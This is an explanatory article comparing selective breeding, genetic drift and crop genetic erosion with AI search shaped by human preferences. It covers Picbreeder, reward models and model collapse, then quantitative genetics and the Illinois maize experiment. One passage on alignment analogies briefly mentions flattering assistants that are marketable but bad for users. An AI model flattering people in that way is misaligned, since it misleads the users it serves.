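# Selective breeding and genetic erosion as an analogy for AI search steered by human taste

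## What does it mean to compare AI search with selective breeding?

Selective breeding is the practice of choosing which plants or animals become the parents of the next generation. Farmers and hobbyists have used it to get heavier ears of wheat, cows that give more milk and dogs of a particular shape. Some AI systems search for new images, texts or designs in a similar way. The system produces a batch of candidates, a person picks the ones they like, and the system builds the next batch from those. Breeders who chose for yield or looks often reduced the genetic variety of their stock, and some of the resulting populations proved fragile. The comparison matters because AI systems that follow human taste might also lose variety and become fragile.

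Suppose a breeder who wants long coats has a litter of eight puppies. She keeps the two with the most promising coats for breeding and sells the other six as pets. Those six may live long lives, but they leave no descendants in her line, so the line loses any genetic variant that only they carried.

Suppose a person sees fifteen small abstract images and clicks on one that looks a bit like an eye. The program discards the other fourteen and fills the next screen with a copy of the chosen image and randomly altered versions of it. Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 until around 2016, worked much like this. For *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the site to study it and drew on historical data containing 9,758 published images and their ancestry.

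A breeder and a person steering an AI search can both start without writing down a goal, and both discard candidates without finding out what other traits those candidates carried.

### The genetics in everyday terms

A gene is a stretch of DNA that affects some trait of the body. Many genes come in several versions, called alleles. For instance, one gene that strongly influences coat length in dogs has an allele for short hair and others for long hair. A dog carries two copies of the gene, one from each parent, so a short-haired dog can carry a hidden long-hair allele and pass it on.

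Alleles that are close together on a chromosome usually pass from parent to puppy together. A stretch of chromosome inherited as a block is called a haplotype. A breeder who picks a puppy for its coat therefore also picks the alleles near the coat allele, whether they are useful or harmful.

The gene pool is the full set of alleles in a breeding population. Animals that never breed pass on no alleles, so a breed with fifty thousand living dogs can still have a small gene pool if a few dozen popular males father most of the puppies. A bottleneck is a sharp, temporary fall in the size of a population. The population can recover its size within a few generations, but not the lost alleles, because descendants can inherit only what the survivors carried. New variants come from mutation, which is slow, or from crossing with animals from elsewhere. Geneticists have formulas for how fast a population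 loses variety, which depends mainly on how many parents it has and how unequally they contribute to the next generation.

*Crop genetic erosion* (Khoury, 2021) defines genetic erosion in crops as the loss of crop diversity in a given area over a given time. Diversity here covers the number of crop species, the number of varieties within a species and the differences between individual plants. If the farmers in a valley replace ten old wheat varieties with one new one, the valley has suffered genetic erosion, even if it grows as much wheat as before and the old varieties survive in the next valley.

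Genetic vulnerability is the exposure of a whole crop or breed to one threat because its members share a weakness. A region can lose half of its varieties and be no more vulnerable to a particular fungus if the remaining ones resist it, or resist it in different ways. Conversely, twenty varieties can all carry the same susceptible gene, and counting them would not reveal this. Genetic erosion makes vulnerability more likely because fewer alternatives remain, but evidence of one does not establish the other.

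The same distinction applies to AI systems. A model that once wrote poems in thirty styles and now writes them in three has lost variety. Thirty products that look different but run on the same underlying model may share a weakness, such as a type of input that makes them all fail.

### Searches that follow taste, and searches that do not

In preference-driven search, people's preferences, or a model trained to predict them, determine which candidates the system keeps and varies. In the simplest form, people choose by hand, as on the website Picbreeder. Each Picbreeder image is the output of a small neural network that takes the position of each point and returns its colour and brightness. The network serves as the image's DNA. When a user picks one image as a parent, the program makes random changes to its network and draws the results. When the user picks several, the program also mixes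 their networks. Earle and colleagues ran their own sessions for twenty generations, slightly fewer than the average human session on the original site.

Earlier programs of this kind mostly served one user at a time, and runs were short because people got tired. Picbreeder got around this with a shared archive of earlier finds from which a new search could start. Users could publish anything interesting they had bred, and months later a stranger could breed it into something else. In one lineage that Earle and colleagues traced, a face led to an eye, the eye to a frog and the frog to a car.

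In a shared archive, users' taste affects both which images they breed and which images later users see. Picbreeder's home screen had sections for the top-rated images, the best new ones and the ones that other users had most often built upon. It also had sections for the latest images and for random ones, which didn't depend on popularity. Unlike an unpopular dog, which eventually dies, an unpopular image stayed in the archive.

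People cannot review millions of outputs, so developers of chatbots and image generators often use a reward model, which is trained on human judgements to score another model's outputs. Typically, raters see two answers to the same request and mark the better one, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. The developers then adjust the main model over many rounds to make it more likely to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In this way, the judgements of a few thousand people, averaged and with some errors added, can shape every answer the main model gives. When a model comes to produce only a few of the many possible kinds of output, researchers call it mode collapse.

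Selection by human taste does not necessarily reduce variety. Earle and colleagues treat Picbreeder as the standard example of human-driven open-ended search, meaning a search with no fixed goal that is meant to keep producing new and worthwhile things. They also point to earlier work in which researchers took images that Picbreeder's users had found, set them as explicit targets, and failed to evolve them. Users who followed their own whims had found images that a search aimed directly at those images did not.

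Other searches use an automatic checker to select results. A proof checker, for example, is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules. An AI system can propose thousands of proofs, and their elegance has no effect on which ones the checker accepts. Tests can select code in a similar way. These searches may also become monotonous, for example if a system keeps returning to one style of proof that has worked before, but human taste isn't the cause. Much real work combines taste with a checker, since a mathematician may choose which theorem the system tries to prove based on what seems interesting.

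### Who has made the comparison

Writers on AI safety first used selective breeding to reply to a comparison between AI training and natural selection. In that older comparison, evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans invented contraception. Training an AI system for some goal might likewise produce a system that pursues something else.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) called natural selection a relatively weak analogy for training a model, because people can deliberately shape the training. Christiano considered animal breeding a closer analogy, and one that points to a "much more tentative conclusion". If people were bred for friendliness and corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction), Christiano thinks they would quite likely turn out friendly and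 corrigible, at least within the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people ran the programme with care, it might break down only at a level far beyond current human abilities. This is one item in a list of disagreements that Christiano mostly states without argument, so it is best read as a considered hunch.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on the comparison with evolution. Gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, adjusts a network's weights (its internal numbers) a little at a time to reduce its errors. The essay starts from the point that breeders control the surroundings in which they select. AI developers do too, since they choose the training text, the reward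 models and the practice tasks.

Dogs are the test case. People bred them to get along with humans, and mostly got what they selected for. Compared with wolves, dogs have strong hormonal responses to human faces, smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol. Most modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and the exceptions are mainly breeds that people selected for aggression.

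The essay also gives two reasons why training should do better than breeding. Gradient descent adjusts every weight directly, while a breeder has to wait for a useful mutation or a lucky combination. A language model can also represent the concept of what people want from a companion, which has no counterpart in a dog's genome, and training can tie the model's behaviour to that concept. However, the essay cautions that a very powerful system with the psychology of a dog might not want a world that people would want, that a flattering assistant can be marketable and bad for its users, and that trained models sometimes generalise in ways that neither dogs nor humans do. It concludes that no analogy can replace experiments on the models themselves.

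This is a fairly hopeful use of the dog analogy, and it concerns dogs' behaviour towards people rather than the health of the breeds or the size of their gene pools. Teacup dogs illustrate how much a breeder can choose, since no such animal would have thrived in the wild. Someone worried about inbreeding would count the same dogs against selective breeding. The hopeful case has a gap, because selection acts on the traits the selector looks at. Traits that nobody checks can drift or change along with the selected ones, as breathing trouble came with the flat faces that people liked in pugs and bulldogs.

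Ruby (2026) also presents the comparison to general readers in *AI is a technology like wheat and horses*, which divides technologies into those that people assemble from parts, such as cars, and living things that people have shaped to suit their needs. A dog, unlike a wolf, is a technology by this definition. Ruby puts AI in the second group, even though we use it through a computer. An engineer can explain why each part of a car is there, but horse breeders did not design the horse's parts. The comparison is about how people produce such technologies and how well they understand them, so it would apply equally to a very diverse population of horses and an inbred one.

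*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) focuses on variety, applying population genetics to successive generations of AI models. Developers sometimes train a new model on the output of an older one. Repeating this many times leads to model collapse, in which the models lose the ability to produce rarer kinds of output. Researchers had already compared this to genetic drift, the chance change in allele frequencies that is stronger in small populations. Gilestro found that a minimal model of a learner retrained on its parent's output follows the textbook mathematics of drift exactly. Adding verified real data in each generation acts like immigration in biology, and its effect depends on the number of real examples, not their share of the total.

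That is good evidence that some of the mathematics of inheritance carries over from organisms to models. But we can't draw conclusions about taste from it, because drift removes variety by chance, without the selection done by a breeder or reward model. Gilestro's results are also not all negative. Language models merged from several specialists outperformed every one of their parents.

### The warning as four premises

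The hopeful argument from dogs and the worry about sameness can both be right. Breeders could have produced animals that are good with people and, in the same process, used up much of the variety in each breed. The hopeful argument is about whether selection hits its target, and the worry is about what happens to everything else. Stated fully, the worry needs four premises:

1. Selection by taste removes variety. If a few much-liked individuals do most of the breeding, alleles that they lack become rare or disappear. A lot depends on whether tastes agree. Breeders who want different things can pull one population apart into many distinct kinds, each of them narrow, and a crowd of users with different tastes might do the same for an AI search. A single reward model that averages over its raters has less chance of doing so.

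2. Lost variety brings fragility. This is the step from erosion to vulnerability. It requires a threat that the surviving types cannot withstand and that some of the lost ones could have, so a fall in diversity does not establish it without further evidence.

3. Preference-driven search works in the relevantly same way. AI systems have no need of chromosomes for this to be true. New candidates must inherit from the chosen ones, though, and the choosing must use up variation faster than the system replaces it. Picbreeder, with its parents and offspring, resembles a kennel more closely than a chatbot does, since training a chatbot usually means adjusting one model and not breeding from a population, and each part of the likeness needs checking separately.

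4. The loss is hard to undo. An allele that has gone from every living animal and every freezer is gone for practical purposes. A computer file costs almost nothing to copy, and a developer who has kept an earlier model or a full archive can go back to it. If that is generally possible, a narrowed AI search is an inconvenience with a known repair. It is less clear what happens when nobody kept the earlier version, or when the people choosing have become so used to the narrow range that they no longer look for anything outside it.

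## How does choosing which individuals breed use up variation?

What breeders want and how few parents they use both affect how fast selection removes variety from a population of plants or animals. These two factors change the gene pool in quite different ways.

### One round of selection

Breeders predict the result of a round of selection with a formula known as the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S

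S is the selection differential, the average of the chosen parents minus the average of the population they came from. R is the response, the average of the offspring minus that population average. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation between individuals that comes from alleles whose effects simply add up, which is the part that offspring reliably inherit. If the heritability of height were 1, the offspring would on average be as tall as their parents. If the tallest plants were tall only because of better soil, the heritability would be 0 and selection would not change the average height.

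*The Response to Phenotypic Selection*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter, gives an example from a maize experiment in Illinois. In 1897 the maize contained 4.78% oil on average. The 24 ears that the breeders chose for seed averaged 5.2%, and the next generation averaged 5.1%. The parents were therefore 0.42 percentage points above the original average (S) and their offspring were 0.32 above it (R). This gives a heritability of 0.32/0.42, or about 0.76, meaning that roughly three quarters of the parents' advantage reached their offspring.

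This need not use up much variation. In a simulation in the same chapter, the average individual carries 100 alleles that increase a trait, and the average selected parent carries 108. One round of selection raises the average frequency of these alleles from 50% to 54%, and the offspring vary almost as much as the previous generation. If the heritability and the selection differential stayed constant, the population would keep changing by the same amount in every generation. But heritability depends on the remaining variation, and a breeding population loses some of that in every generation, even without selection.

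### Loss by chance

A parent with two different alleles of a gene passes on one of them at random. If it has two offspring, the chance that neither inherits a particular allele is one in four, and if no other animal carries that allele, the population loses it. Genetic drift is the combined effect of such chance events, which mostly cancel out in a large population.

Geneticists often measure variation by heterozygosity, the chance that two copies of a gene, drawn at random from the population, are different alleles. LibreTexts' *Genetic Drift and Neutral Diversity* derives how fast it falls. N parents have 2N copies of each gene between them. Two copies drawn from their offspring have a 1/(2N) chance of descending from the same parental copy, and in that case they are identical, leaving aside new mutations. Otherwise they differ as often as two copies in the parents' generation did. Heterozygosity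 therefore shrinks by a fraction 1/(2N) per generation, and after t generations it is

H_t = H_0 × (1 − 1/(2N_e))^t

The formula uses N_e, the effective population size, instead of N because real populations seldom meet the conditions of the derivation. N_e is the size of an ideal population that would lose variation as fast as the real one. An ideal population has a constant number of parents, half of them male, and all parents have the same chance of leaving offspring.

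The black-footed ferret of North America went through a severe bottleneck. After outbreaks of disease in 1985, conservationists took the 18 remaining wild animals into captivity, where seven of them reproduced. More than 300 of their descendants now live in the wild, but their heterozygosity is still low.

A breeder can create a bottleneck without any fall in the size of the herd. Half of the gene copies in each generation come from fathers, however few fathers there are. Two randomly drawn copies both come from fathers a quarter of the time, and with five equally used fathers there is then a one in five chance that they come from the same animal. The geneticist Sewall Wright worked out the general case in 1931. For N_m fathers and N_f mothers,

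N_e = 4 × N_m × N_f / (N_m + N_f)

A herd with 5 sires and 500 dams has an N_e of 10,000/505, or about 20, and loses about 40% of its heterozygosity over 20 generations. A herd with 250 sires and 250 dams has almost the same number of parents, but its N_e is 500 and it loses only about 2%. Adding 500 dams to the first herd would hardly help, because N_e stays below 20 with only five sires. Using ten sires instead would raise N_e to 39 and cut the loss to 23%.

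The formula assumes that all sires do equally well, which they rarely do. Hill's *Impact of selection on effective population size* gives a version for N parents that mate in pairs: N_e = 4N/(2 + V), where V is the variance in how many of a pair's offspring become parents themselves. If families differ only by chance, V is 2 and N_e equals N. If a few families supply most of the next generation and V rises to 10, N_e falls to a third of N. If every pair contributes exactly two breeding offspring, V is 0 and N_e is twice N. Popular sires in dog breeds raise V, which can greatly reduce N_e.

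### Inbreeding and its costs

The inbreeding coefficient, F, is the chance that an individual's two copies of a gene descend from the same ancestral copy. UBC's *Genetic Drift* shows that a population whose average F has risen from 0 to 0.4 has lost, on average, 40% of its original heterozygosity. If the effects of the genes behind a trait simply add together, drift reduces the trait's heritable variation by the same proportion.

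Breeders can avoid inbred matings and still cause inbreeding in the next generation. *Trends in genetic diversity for all Kennel Club registered pedigree dog breeds*, by Lewis, Abhayaratne and Blott, gives the example of a small population in which breeders mate one unrelated male to every female. The puppies all have an inbreeding coefficient (F) of 0, but they share a father, so when they breed with each other, their offspring have an F of 0.125.

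Inbreeding does harm mainly through recessive alleles, which have little or no effect in a single copy. Every animal carries some that would damage its health if it had two copies. Suppose that 1% of the copies of a gene in a population are a harmful recessive allele. When unrelated animals mate, one offspring in 10,000 receives two copies. Among offspring with an F of 0.125, about one in 750 does. Many genes have such alleles, and together they make inbred animals less healthy and less fertile on average, which is called inbreeding depression.

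Lewis and colleagues cite the rules of thumb that the loss of diversity speeds up dramatically when N_e is below 100, and that a population with an N_e below 50 is at high risk from inbreeding. At an N_e of 50, F rises by about 0.01 per generation. These thresholds are useful warning levels, though the formula for heterozygosity has no sudden break at either number.

Harmful alleles can also become more common in a small population. Selection normally keeps them rare, because the individuals that suffer from them leave fewer offspring. If drift is stronger than this selection, it can make a harmful allele common by chance. Allaby, Ware and Kistler (2018), in *A re‐evaluation of the domestication bottleneck from archaeogenomic evidence*, calculated how large N_e must be for selection to overcome drift when the allele is recessive and the plant mates with other plants. For a selection strength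 of 1.5%, which other researchers had found in maize, N_e would have to be considerably larger than 4,220.

### Changes that nobody selected for

Drift affects the whole genome. Selection also has side effects, but they are concentrated near the selected genes and in traits that share genes with the chosen trait.

Suppose one dog has a new allele for a coat that breeders want. Every later copy of the allele descends from that dog's chromosome. Paired chromosomes exchange segments when an animal makes eggs or sperm, so within a few generations the distant parts of the chromosome come from other dogs. The haplotype, the set of variants close to the coat allele that are inherited with it, stays mostly intact. If breeders keep only dogs with the new coat, this haplotype replaces all the others in the breed, and the variation around the coat gene disappears. Geneticists call this a selective sweep.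 Walsh (2020), in *Hitchhiking and Selective Sweeps*, explains that a neutral mutation can reach a high frequency because it lies near a favoured one. A harmful allele near the coat gene can spread in the same way if breeders select strongly enough for the coat.

Correlated response is a change in one trait when breeders select for another. It can happen because one gene affects both traits or because the genes for them are close together on a chromosome. Dudley's (2007) review of the Illinois maize experiment, *From Means to QTL*, gives a clear example. In a strain that breeders selected only for protein, protein content rose from 22.8% to 26.9% between generations 67 and 99, while starch fell from 32.7% to 23.4%. Oil did not change significantly. In a cross between the high-protein and low-protein strains, geneticists found that 40 of the 50 genome regions affecting protein also affected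 starch. Dudley concludes that it will be difficult to raise protein or oil without lowering starch.

### Robertson's limit

In 1960 the geneticist Alan Robertson published a theory of how much a breeder can gain in total before the variation runs out. Its simplest form assumes a closed population with no new mutations, and a trait affected by very many genes whose small effects add up. Under these assumptions, selection barely changes the frequency of any one allele, and drift causes nearly all the loss of variation.

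Under these assumptions, heritable variation shrinks by a fraction 1/(2N_e) each generation, and the gain from selection shrinks in proportion. Each generation therefore gains 1 − 1/(2N_e) times as much as the one before. The total gain is at most 2N_e times the first generation's gain, and half of it arrives within about 1.4 × N_e generations.

A breeder who keeps only a few extreme animals gets a large selection differential and quick progress, but a small N_e. Hill and Rasbash (1986) write in *Models of long term artificial selection in finite population* that high selection intensity "increases short term but reduces long term response".

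The table applies the theory to a breeder who measures 100 animals per generation for a trait with a heritability of 0.1. It assumes N_e equals the number of animals kept. Gains are in standard deviations, which measure how widely the animals differ.

| Animals kept out of 100 | Gain in the first generation | Upper limit on total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 5.6 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 8.0 |
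| 80 | 0.04 | 5.6 |

Breeding from ten animals instead of fifty more than doubles early progress, but the limit on total progress is less than half as high. The population with ten parents stays ahead for about 50 generations, so a cattle breeder would never see the other one overtake it and has little personal reason to choose the slower method.

Keeping half the animals gives the highest limit, as *Long-term Response* also notes, but this assumes unlimited time. *Can quantitative and population genetics help us understand evolutionary computation?* applies the theory to computer programs that imitate evolution, and instead fixes the total number of individuals across all generations. Under that constraint, if the population size is constant, it is best to keep about 27% in each generation.

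The same paper compares the theory with selection experiments on maize, mice and fruit flies. After 50 generations, the responses were about 10–20% below the prediction, which is close for a theory that uses so little information about the genes. The paper suggests that the likely reason for the gap is selection on alleles of large effect, which the simple theory leaves out.

Even without drift, the total gain has a ceiling, because a population can do no better than to have every favourable allele in every individual. Hill and Rasbash give an example with fairly typical heritability and selection, where 200 genes affect the trait and the alleles start at equal frequencies. With an N_e of 50 or more, nearly all the favourable alleles spread to every individual, the final gain is about eight standard deviations, and extra parents add little. If many favourable alleles start rare, a larger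 population always raises the limit, because fewer of them are lost by chance.

### A century of selection in Illinois

A closed population can retain variation for a long time under strong selection. The best-known evidence is the Illinois experiment, which C. G. Hopkins began in 1896 by founding four strains from a single variety of maize, Burr's White. Breeders selected one strain for high oil in the kernel, one for low oil, one for high protein and one for low protein. Every year they analysed ears from each strain and used about one in five for seed, most recently 12 out of 60. They brought in no maize from outside.

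By 2004 the average oil content of the high-oil strain had risen from 4.7% to 22.1%. After 61 generations, the high and low strains differed by 34 times the original standard deviation for oil and 19 times for protein, and their averages were outside the range of any unselected maize. Around that time, the geneticist Douglas Falconer expected selection to work for roughly twenty or thirty generations, based on experiments on mice and fruit flies that *Limits to artificial selection for body weight in the mouse* discusses. The high-oil and high-protein strains in Illinois were still responding to selection after 100 generations.

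The low strains did stop making progress after generation 76, but a trait can stop changing while variation remains. The low-oil strain was close to 0% oil, so it could hardly go lower. The low-protein strain was presumably at the minimum that a seed needs to survive, according to *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*.

The breeders had tested directly for remaining variation after generation 48, when they split off part of each strain and began selecting it in the opposite direction. This would have had no effect if the variation had been gone. Two generations later, three of the four reversed strains seemed to be moving back. After seven generations, the breeders began selecting part of the reversed high-oil strain for high oil again, and its oil content rose. After about 20 generations, all four reversed strains had changed significantly.

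The breeder's equation, in which gain per generation equals heritability times the selection differential, helps explain how the high-oil strain kept gaining oil. Heritability fell from 0.50 in the first nine generations to 0.08 in the later ones, but the gain per generation fell only from about 0.22 percentage points to 0.16. The selection differential must therefore have grown from roughly 0.4 percentage points to about 2. This was possible because ears in the strain had come to differ more from one another in absolute terms, so the best ones were much further above the average.

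The gene pool shrank even though the response stayed steady. Dudley puts F above 0.8 in every strain by generation 70, which means that more than 80% of the original heterozygosity should have been lost at genes that selection did not affect. An F of 0.8 after 70 generations corresponds to an N_e of about 22. With that N_e and the high-oil strain's early progress, Robertson's formula predicts a total gain of at most about 10 percentage points, but the strain gained more than 17. The uncertainty in the early gains is too small to explain the difference, so at least one of the simple assumptions must have failed.

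Dudley discusses four reasons for the long response. The first is that many genes affect oil and protein, and the favourable alleles were fairly rare in Burr's White. When selection makes a rare allele more common, variation at that gene increases until the allele reaches a frequency of one half, then falls. Statistical estimates put the average starting frequency of the favourable alleles for oil at 20–25%. Crosses between the high and low strains support the idea of many genes. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports that these crosses revealed at least 50 regions of the genome that contributed to the difference in oil, none of which accounted for more than 2% of it.

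Interactions between genes can also create usable variation without any new mutation. An allele that had no effect on oil in the original maize may gain one once selection has changed the rest of the genome. If the effects of genes added up, a cross between two strains would have an oil content halfway between theirs. Crosses between the high-oil and low-oil strains had less oil than this midpoint, while a cross between the high-oil strain and its reversed offshoot had more.

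In generation 53 the breeders also began adding nitrogen fertiliser, and the gain in the high-protein strain rose from 0.14 to 0.26 percentage points per generation. The extra nitrogen presumably let alleles for high protein show their effect, so the breeders could select them.

The remaining explanation is mutation. Some geneticists think the Illinois results can't be explained without it, though Dudley objects that they didn't consider interactions between genes. *Standing variation and new mutations both contribute to a fast response* describes another maize experiment, which selected for flowering time in plants that were highly inbred from the start. Within a few generations the plants differed strikingly from the original seed. New mutations probably supplied part of the variation, so they plausibly contributed in Illinois too.

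These explanations are compatible, and the evidence is strongest for the one based on the large number of genes. The result therefore doesn't extend to traits controlled by one or two genes, such as some coat types in dogs. A breeder can fix the desired alleles for such a trait in a few generations, which leaves no variation in it to select.

### The preference and the number of parents

If the owner of the herd with 5 sires and 500 dams picks the sires by lottery, the herd still loses about 40% of its heterozygosity in 20 generations, because the formula depends only on the numbers of sires and dams. The herd loses alleles at random across the genome, whether or not they are useful. If the owner instead breeds only black cattle but uses 250 of each sex, alleles for other colours become rare or vanish, along with some of the variation near the colour genes. The rest of the genome loses only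 about 2% of its heterozygosity over the same period.

Selection and drift were probably both at work in the Illinois maize. After 68 generations, geneticists compared the high-oil and low-oil strains at six marker genes, and drift could largely account for the differences. Another study found 49 markers whose frequencies had changed in ways that fit the selection for oil. *Genes and genetics belong to maize haploid induction* describes both results.

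A strong preference also reduces the effective number of parents. Relatives resemble each other, so a breeder who picks the best animals often picks brothers and sisters, and then their offspring in the next generation. Robertson pointed this out in 1961, but Hill later found in simulations that Robertson's formula exaggerated the effect. Wray and Thompson explained why in 1990. The offspring of a chosen animal inherit part of its advantage, but they compete against a generation that has also improved. Even with this correction, selection could make inbreeding build up about 75% faster than in an unselected population.

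Breeders can reduce the loss of variation without changing which traits they prefer. Some began to limit how many offspring they kept from their most extreme animals, and later schemes maximize progress at a fixed rate of inbreeding. These limits protect variation in the rest of the genome, but they do little to preserve the alleles that the breeder is selecting against.

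## How much diversity have crops lost, and when?

About 9,000 years ago, farmers in southern Mexico began turning teosinte, a wild grass, into maize. A teosinte plant has many small ears, each with a few kernels in hard cases, and the ears fall apart when ripe. A maize plant has one or two large ears with hundreds of bare kernels that stay on the cob.

The standard account of how crops lost diversity is the domestication bottleneck. The first farmers took seed from a small part of the wild population, so their crop began with only some of its alleles. They then kept seed from the plants that suited them, which cut the number of parents further. Later the crop spread and its numbers grew, but the missing alleles did not return. On this account, most of the loss happened early and quickly.

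Geneticists usually measure the loss by nucleotide diversity, the average share of DNA positions at which two randomly chosen copies of the genome differ. *The genetic architecture of the maize progenitor, teosinte* (Chen, Samayoa and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier estimates that maize has on average 30% less nucleotide diversity than teosinte, and over 65% less in genes under selection. The average is uncertain, since Allaby and colleagues cite another estimate of only about 17%.

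Chen and colleagues also grew more than 4,000 offspring each from one teosinte population and one maize landrace, a traditional variety that farmers maintain with their own seed. They found 451 stretches of the genome where differences between teosinte plants affected any of 18 traits, but only 213 in maize. For kernel weight, the number fell from 52 to 6. The loss was greatest in traits of the ear and grain, which early farmers presumably cared about, while some branching traits had slightly more stretches in maize. However, these stretches explain only about a quarter of the heritable variation in either plant. The rest comes from genes with effects too small to detect one by one.

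### The cost of domestication

Geneticists call the build-up of harmful alleles in crops and livestock the "cost of domestication". Wang, Beissinger and colleagues (2017), in *The interplay of demography and selection during maize domestication and expansion*, looked for this build-up in the genomes of 31 maize landraces and four teosinte plants. They identified probable harmful alleles by comparing 13 plant species, because a mutation is likely to do damage at a DNA position that has hardly changed in millions of years of evolution.

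The comparison with teosinte used maize from the Mexican lowlands, close to where the crop originated. Maize carried more harmful alleles, but how many more depends on the method of counting. An additive model assumes that each copy of a harmful allele does the same damage, and by that count maize had less than 10% more than teosinte. A recessive model counts only the positions where a plant has two copies, and by that count maize had 20–30% more. Drift had made many of these alleles universal in maize. Every plant in the maize sample had two copies of the harmful allele at 57,881 positions, compared with 26,947 in teosinte.

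If hitchhiking had also spread harmful alleles, they would be concentrated near the genes that farmers selected. Wang and colleagues checked 420 such genes and found no more harmful alleles around them than around randomly chosen genes. In maize, then, harmful alleles seem to have spread mainly because there were few parents, and much less because of the traits that farmers chose.

These are predictions from DNA, but an experiment on living plants supports them. *Domestication reshaped the genetic basis of inbreeding depression in a maize landrace* (Samayoa, Olukolu and colleagues, 2021) compared self-fertilised offspring with offspring of two different parents in the same two populations that Chen and colleagues used. Inbreeding did more harm in maize than in teosinte for 15 of the 18 traits. One generation of self-fertilisation changed the ear and grain traits by an average of 32% in maize,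 about twice as much as in teosinte. Maize had fewer positions at which harmful alleles still varied, but those alleles were more common, so an average maize plant carried more of them.

In *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Genetic Mutational Load Throughout Tomato Domestication History*, Razifard, Visa and colleagues (2025) compared 253 genomes of wild, semi-domesticated and cultivated tomatoes. Modern tomatoes had fewer harmful alleles per plant than wild ones, but they also had fewer variants of every other kind. A bottleneck removes harmful and harmless variants alike, so the lower total is weak evidence of how well selection was working.

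Razifard and colleagues therefore divided the number of harmful mutations by the number of harmless ones that also change a protein. This ratio rose in the first stage of domestication, in Ecuador. At 103 positions, most modern tomato plants now have two copies of an allele that is probably harmful, and some of the affected genes are involved in disease resistance, heat tolerance or flavour. A few of these alleles may be harmless or even useful on a farm, because the researchers identified harmful alleles by what evolution preserved in the wild.

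### Did the loss happen early?

Comparing living maize with living teosinte cannot show when maize lost diversity. By the formula for heterozygosity, which leaves out new mutations and crosses with wild plants, a crop could lose 30% of its diversity in ten generations at an effective population size of about 14, or in 9,000 generations at about 12,600. After 4,500 generations, the second crop would have lost about 16%, while the first would have lost its 30% long before.

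DNA from old seeds and cobs can distinguish between these histories because it provides measurements from the time in between. Few specimens survive, so it is hard to compare many plants from one period. Allaby and colleagues therefore measured heterozygosity within single plants, which is the share of variable DNA positions at which a plant has two different alleles. They used today's wild plants as the starting point.

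None of the three crops examined had the expected early drop in diversity. Barley grains about 6,000 years old, from Yoram Cave in Israel, had roughly the same heterozygosity as wild and modern barley. Maize about 2,000 years old, from Turkey Pen in Utah, had somewhat more than teosinte.

Sorghum lost diversity, measured as heterozygosity, at a roughly constant rate for thousands of years after people domesticated it. A domestication bottleneck should have caused a steep drop and then a levelling off. Sorghum's harmful mutations also increased over time. Allaby and colleagues suggest that farmers caused many small bottlenecks by setting aside part of each harvest as seed, and they prefer the term "cost of agriculture" to "cost of domestication". But the evidence on harmful mutations in sorghum is mixed. Razifard and colleagues cite a comparison that found a higher load in domesticated maize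 but not in domesticated sorghum, perhaps because sorghum came to fertilise itself more often, which exposes recessive alleles to selection.

Allaby and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that traits such as seeds that stay on the plant could hardly have spread in a very small population. Archaeological remains suggest that selection for these traits was about as weak as natural selection, and drift would have overwhelmed it in a population that small.

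They attribute part of the gap in diversity between crops and their wild relatives to the fact that wild plants live in separate local populations. If a crop descends from only a few of these populations, comparing it with the whole wild species overstates the loss, because the crop's ancestors never had some of the missing variation. This matters for dating a bottleneck, but less for a breeder looking for a resistance gene, since the crop lacks the gene either way.

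Wang and colleagues still described a bottleneck in maize, but one lasting about 9,000 generations. They estimated past population sizes from living maize and found that recovery began only 1,100 to 2,400 years ago. Diversity also fell with distance from the region where maize originated, as it would if each group of migrants took only some of the ears with them. Their view of the timing is close to that of Allaby and colleagues.

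The barley evidence has since changed. Civáň, Fricano and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic erosion in domesticated barley*, object that heterozygosity is a poor measure of diversity in a plant that mostly fertilises itself. Nearly every barley plant has low heterozygosity, even in a diverse field. A single grain's heterozygosity depends largely on how recently two different plants crossed in its ancestry.

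They also applied two other measures to the grains from Yoram Cave. The first was the DNA of chloroplasts, the parts of plant cells that capture light, which have a small genome of their own. Of the barley landraces and modern varieties sampled across Europe, 97.6% have either the same chloroplast type or one that differs from it by a single mutation. Five grains from the cave had three very different types, two of which are almost absent from today's crop. The second measure was the number of variants found in no other plant in the sample. The one grain with good enough DNA had proportionally more of these than any modern cultivated barley.

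Cultivated barley has therefore lost diversity within the past 6,000 years. This supports the late timing that Allaby and colleagues proposed, but undermines the barley measurements they relied on. It does not rule out a large earlier loss, which Civáň and colleagues think also happened.

They also found that the measured loss grows with the number of wild plants sampled. With 30 wild plants, about half of the wild variants also turned up in cultivated barley, compared with 34% for 105 plants and 24% for 266. Earlier studies had found that landraces kept 73% to 80% of the wild diversity. The figures are compatible because a crop can lose most of the rare alleles while keeping most of the common variation. A rare variant adds very little to an average difference between genomes but counts as much as any other in a list of variants.

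Civáň and colleagues suspect that the drying of the Sahara and Arabia destroyed local barley populations. They doubt that genetic drift was responsible, since farmers sow more than two million barley plants per hectare. That argument is weak, because a field of two million plants can descend from a few parents and so have a small effective population size. The climate hypothesis depends on similarities between the cave grains, a wild plant from Libya and Ethiopian barley, and needs more samples. If it is right, much of barley's loss of diversity had nothing to do with farmers' preferences.

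### The figure of 75%

Modern plant breeding caused a different kind of loss when farmers replaced many landraces with a few uniform, high-yielding varieties. In *Crop Genetic Diversity under the CGIAR Lens*, Fenzi traces the term "genetic erosion" to a 1967 conference on this problem at the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) in Rome.

The best-known estimate of the loss also comes from FAO, which stated in 1993 that crops had lost about 75% of their genetic diversity since the beginning of the century. In a comment under *Building the SDGs on dodgy premises* (2017), a post on an agricultural biodiversity blog, Cary Fowler, who wrote the book *Shattering* with Pat Mooney, traced the figure to a prediction by Erna Bennett of FAO. She expected that if Europe introduced a common catalogue of varieties and removed many of them from sale, it would eventually lose three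 quarters of its varieties.

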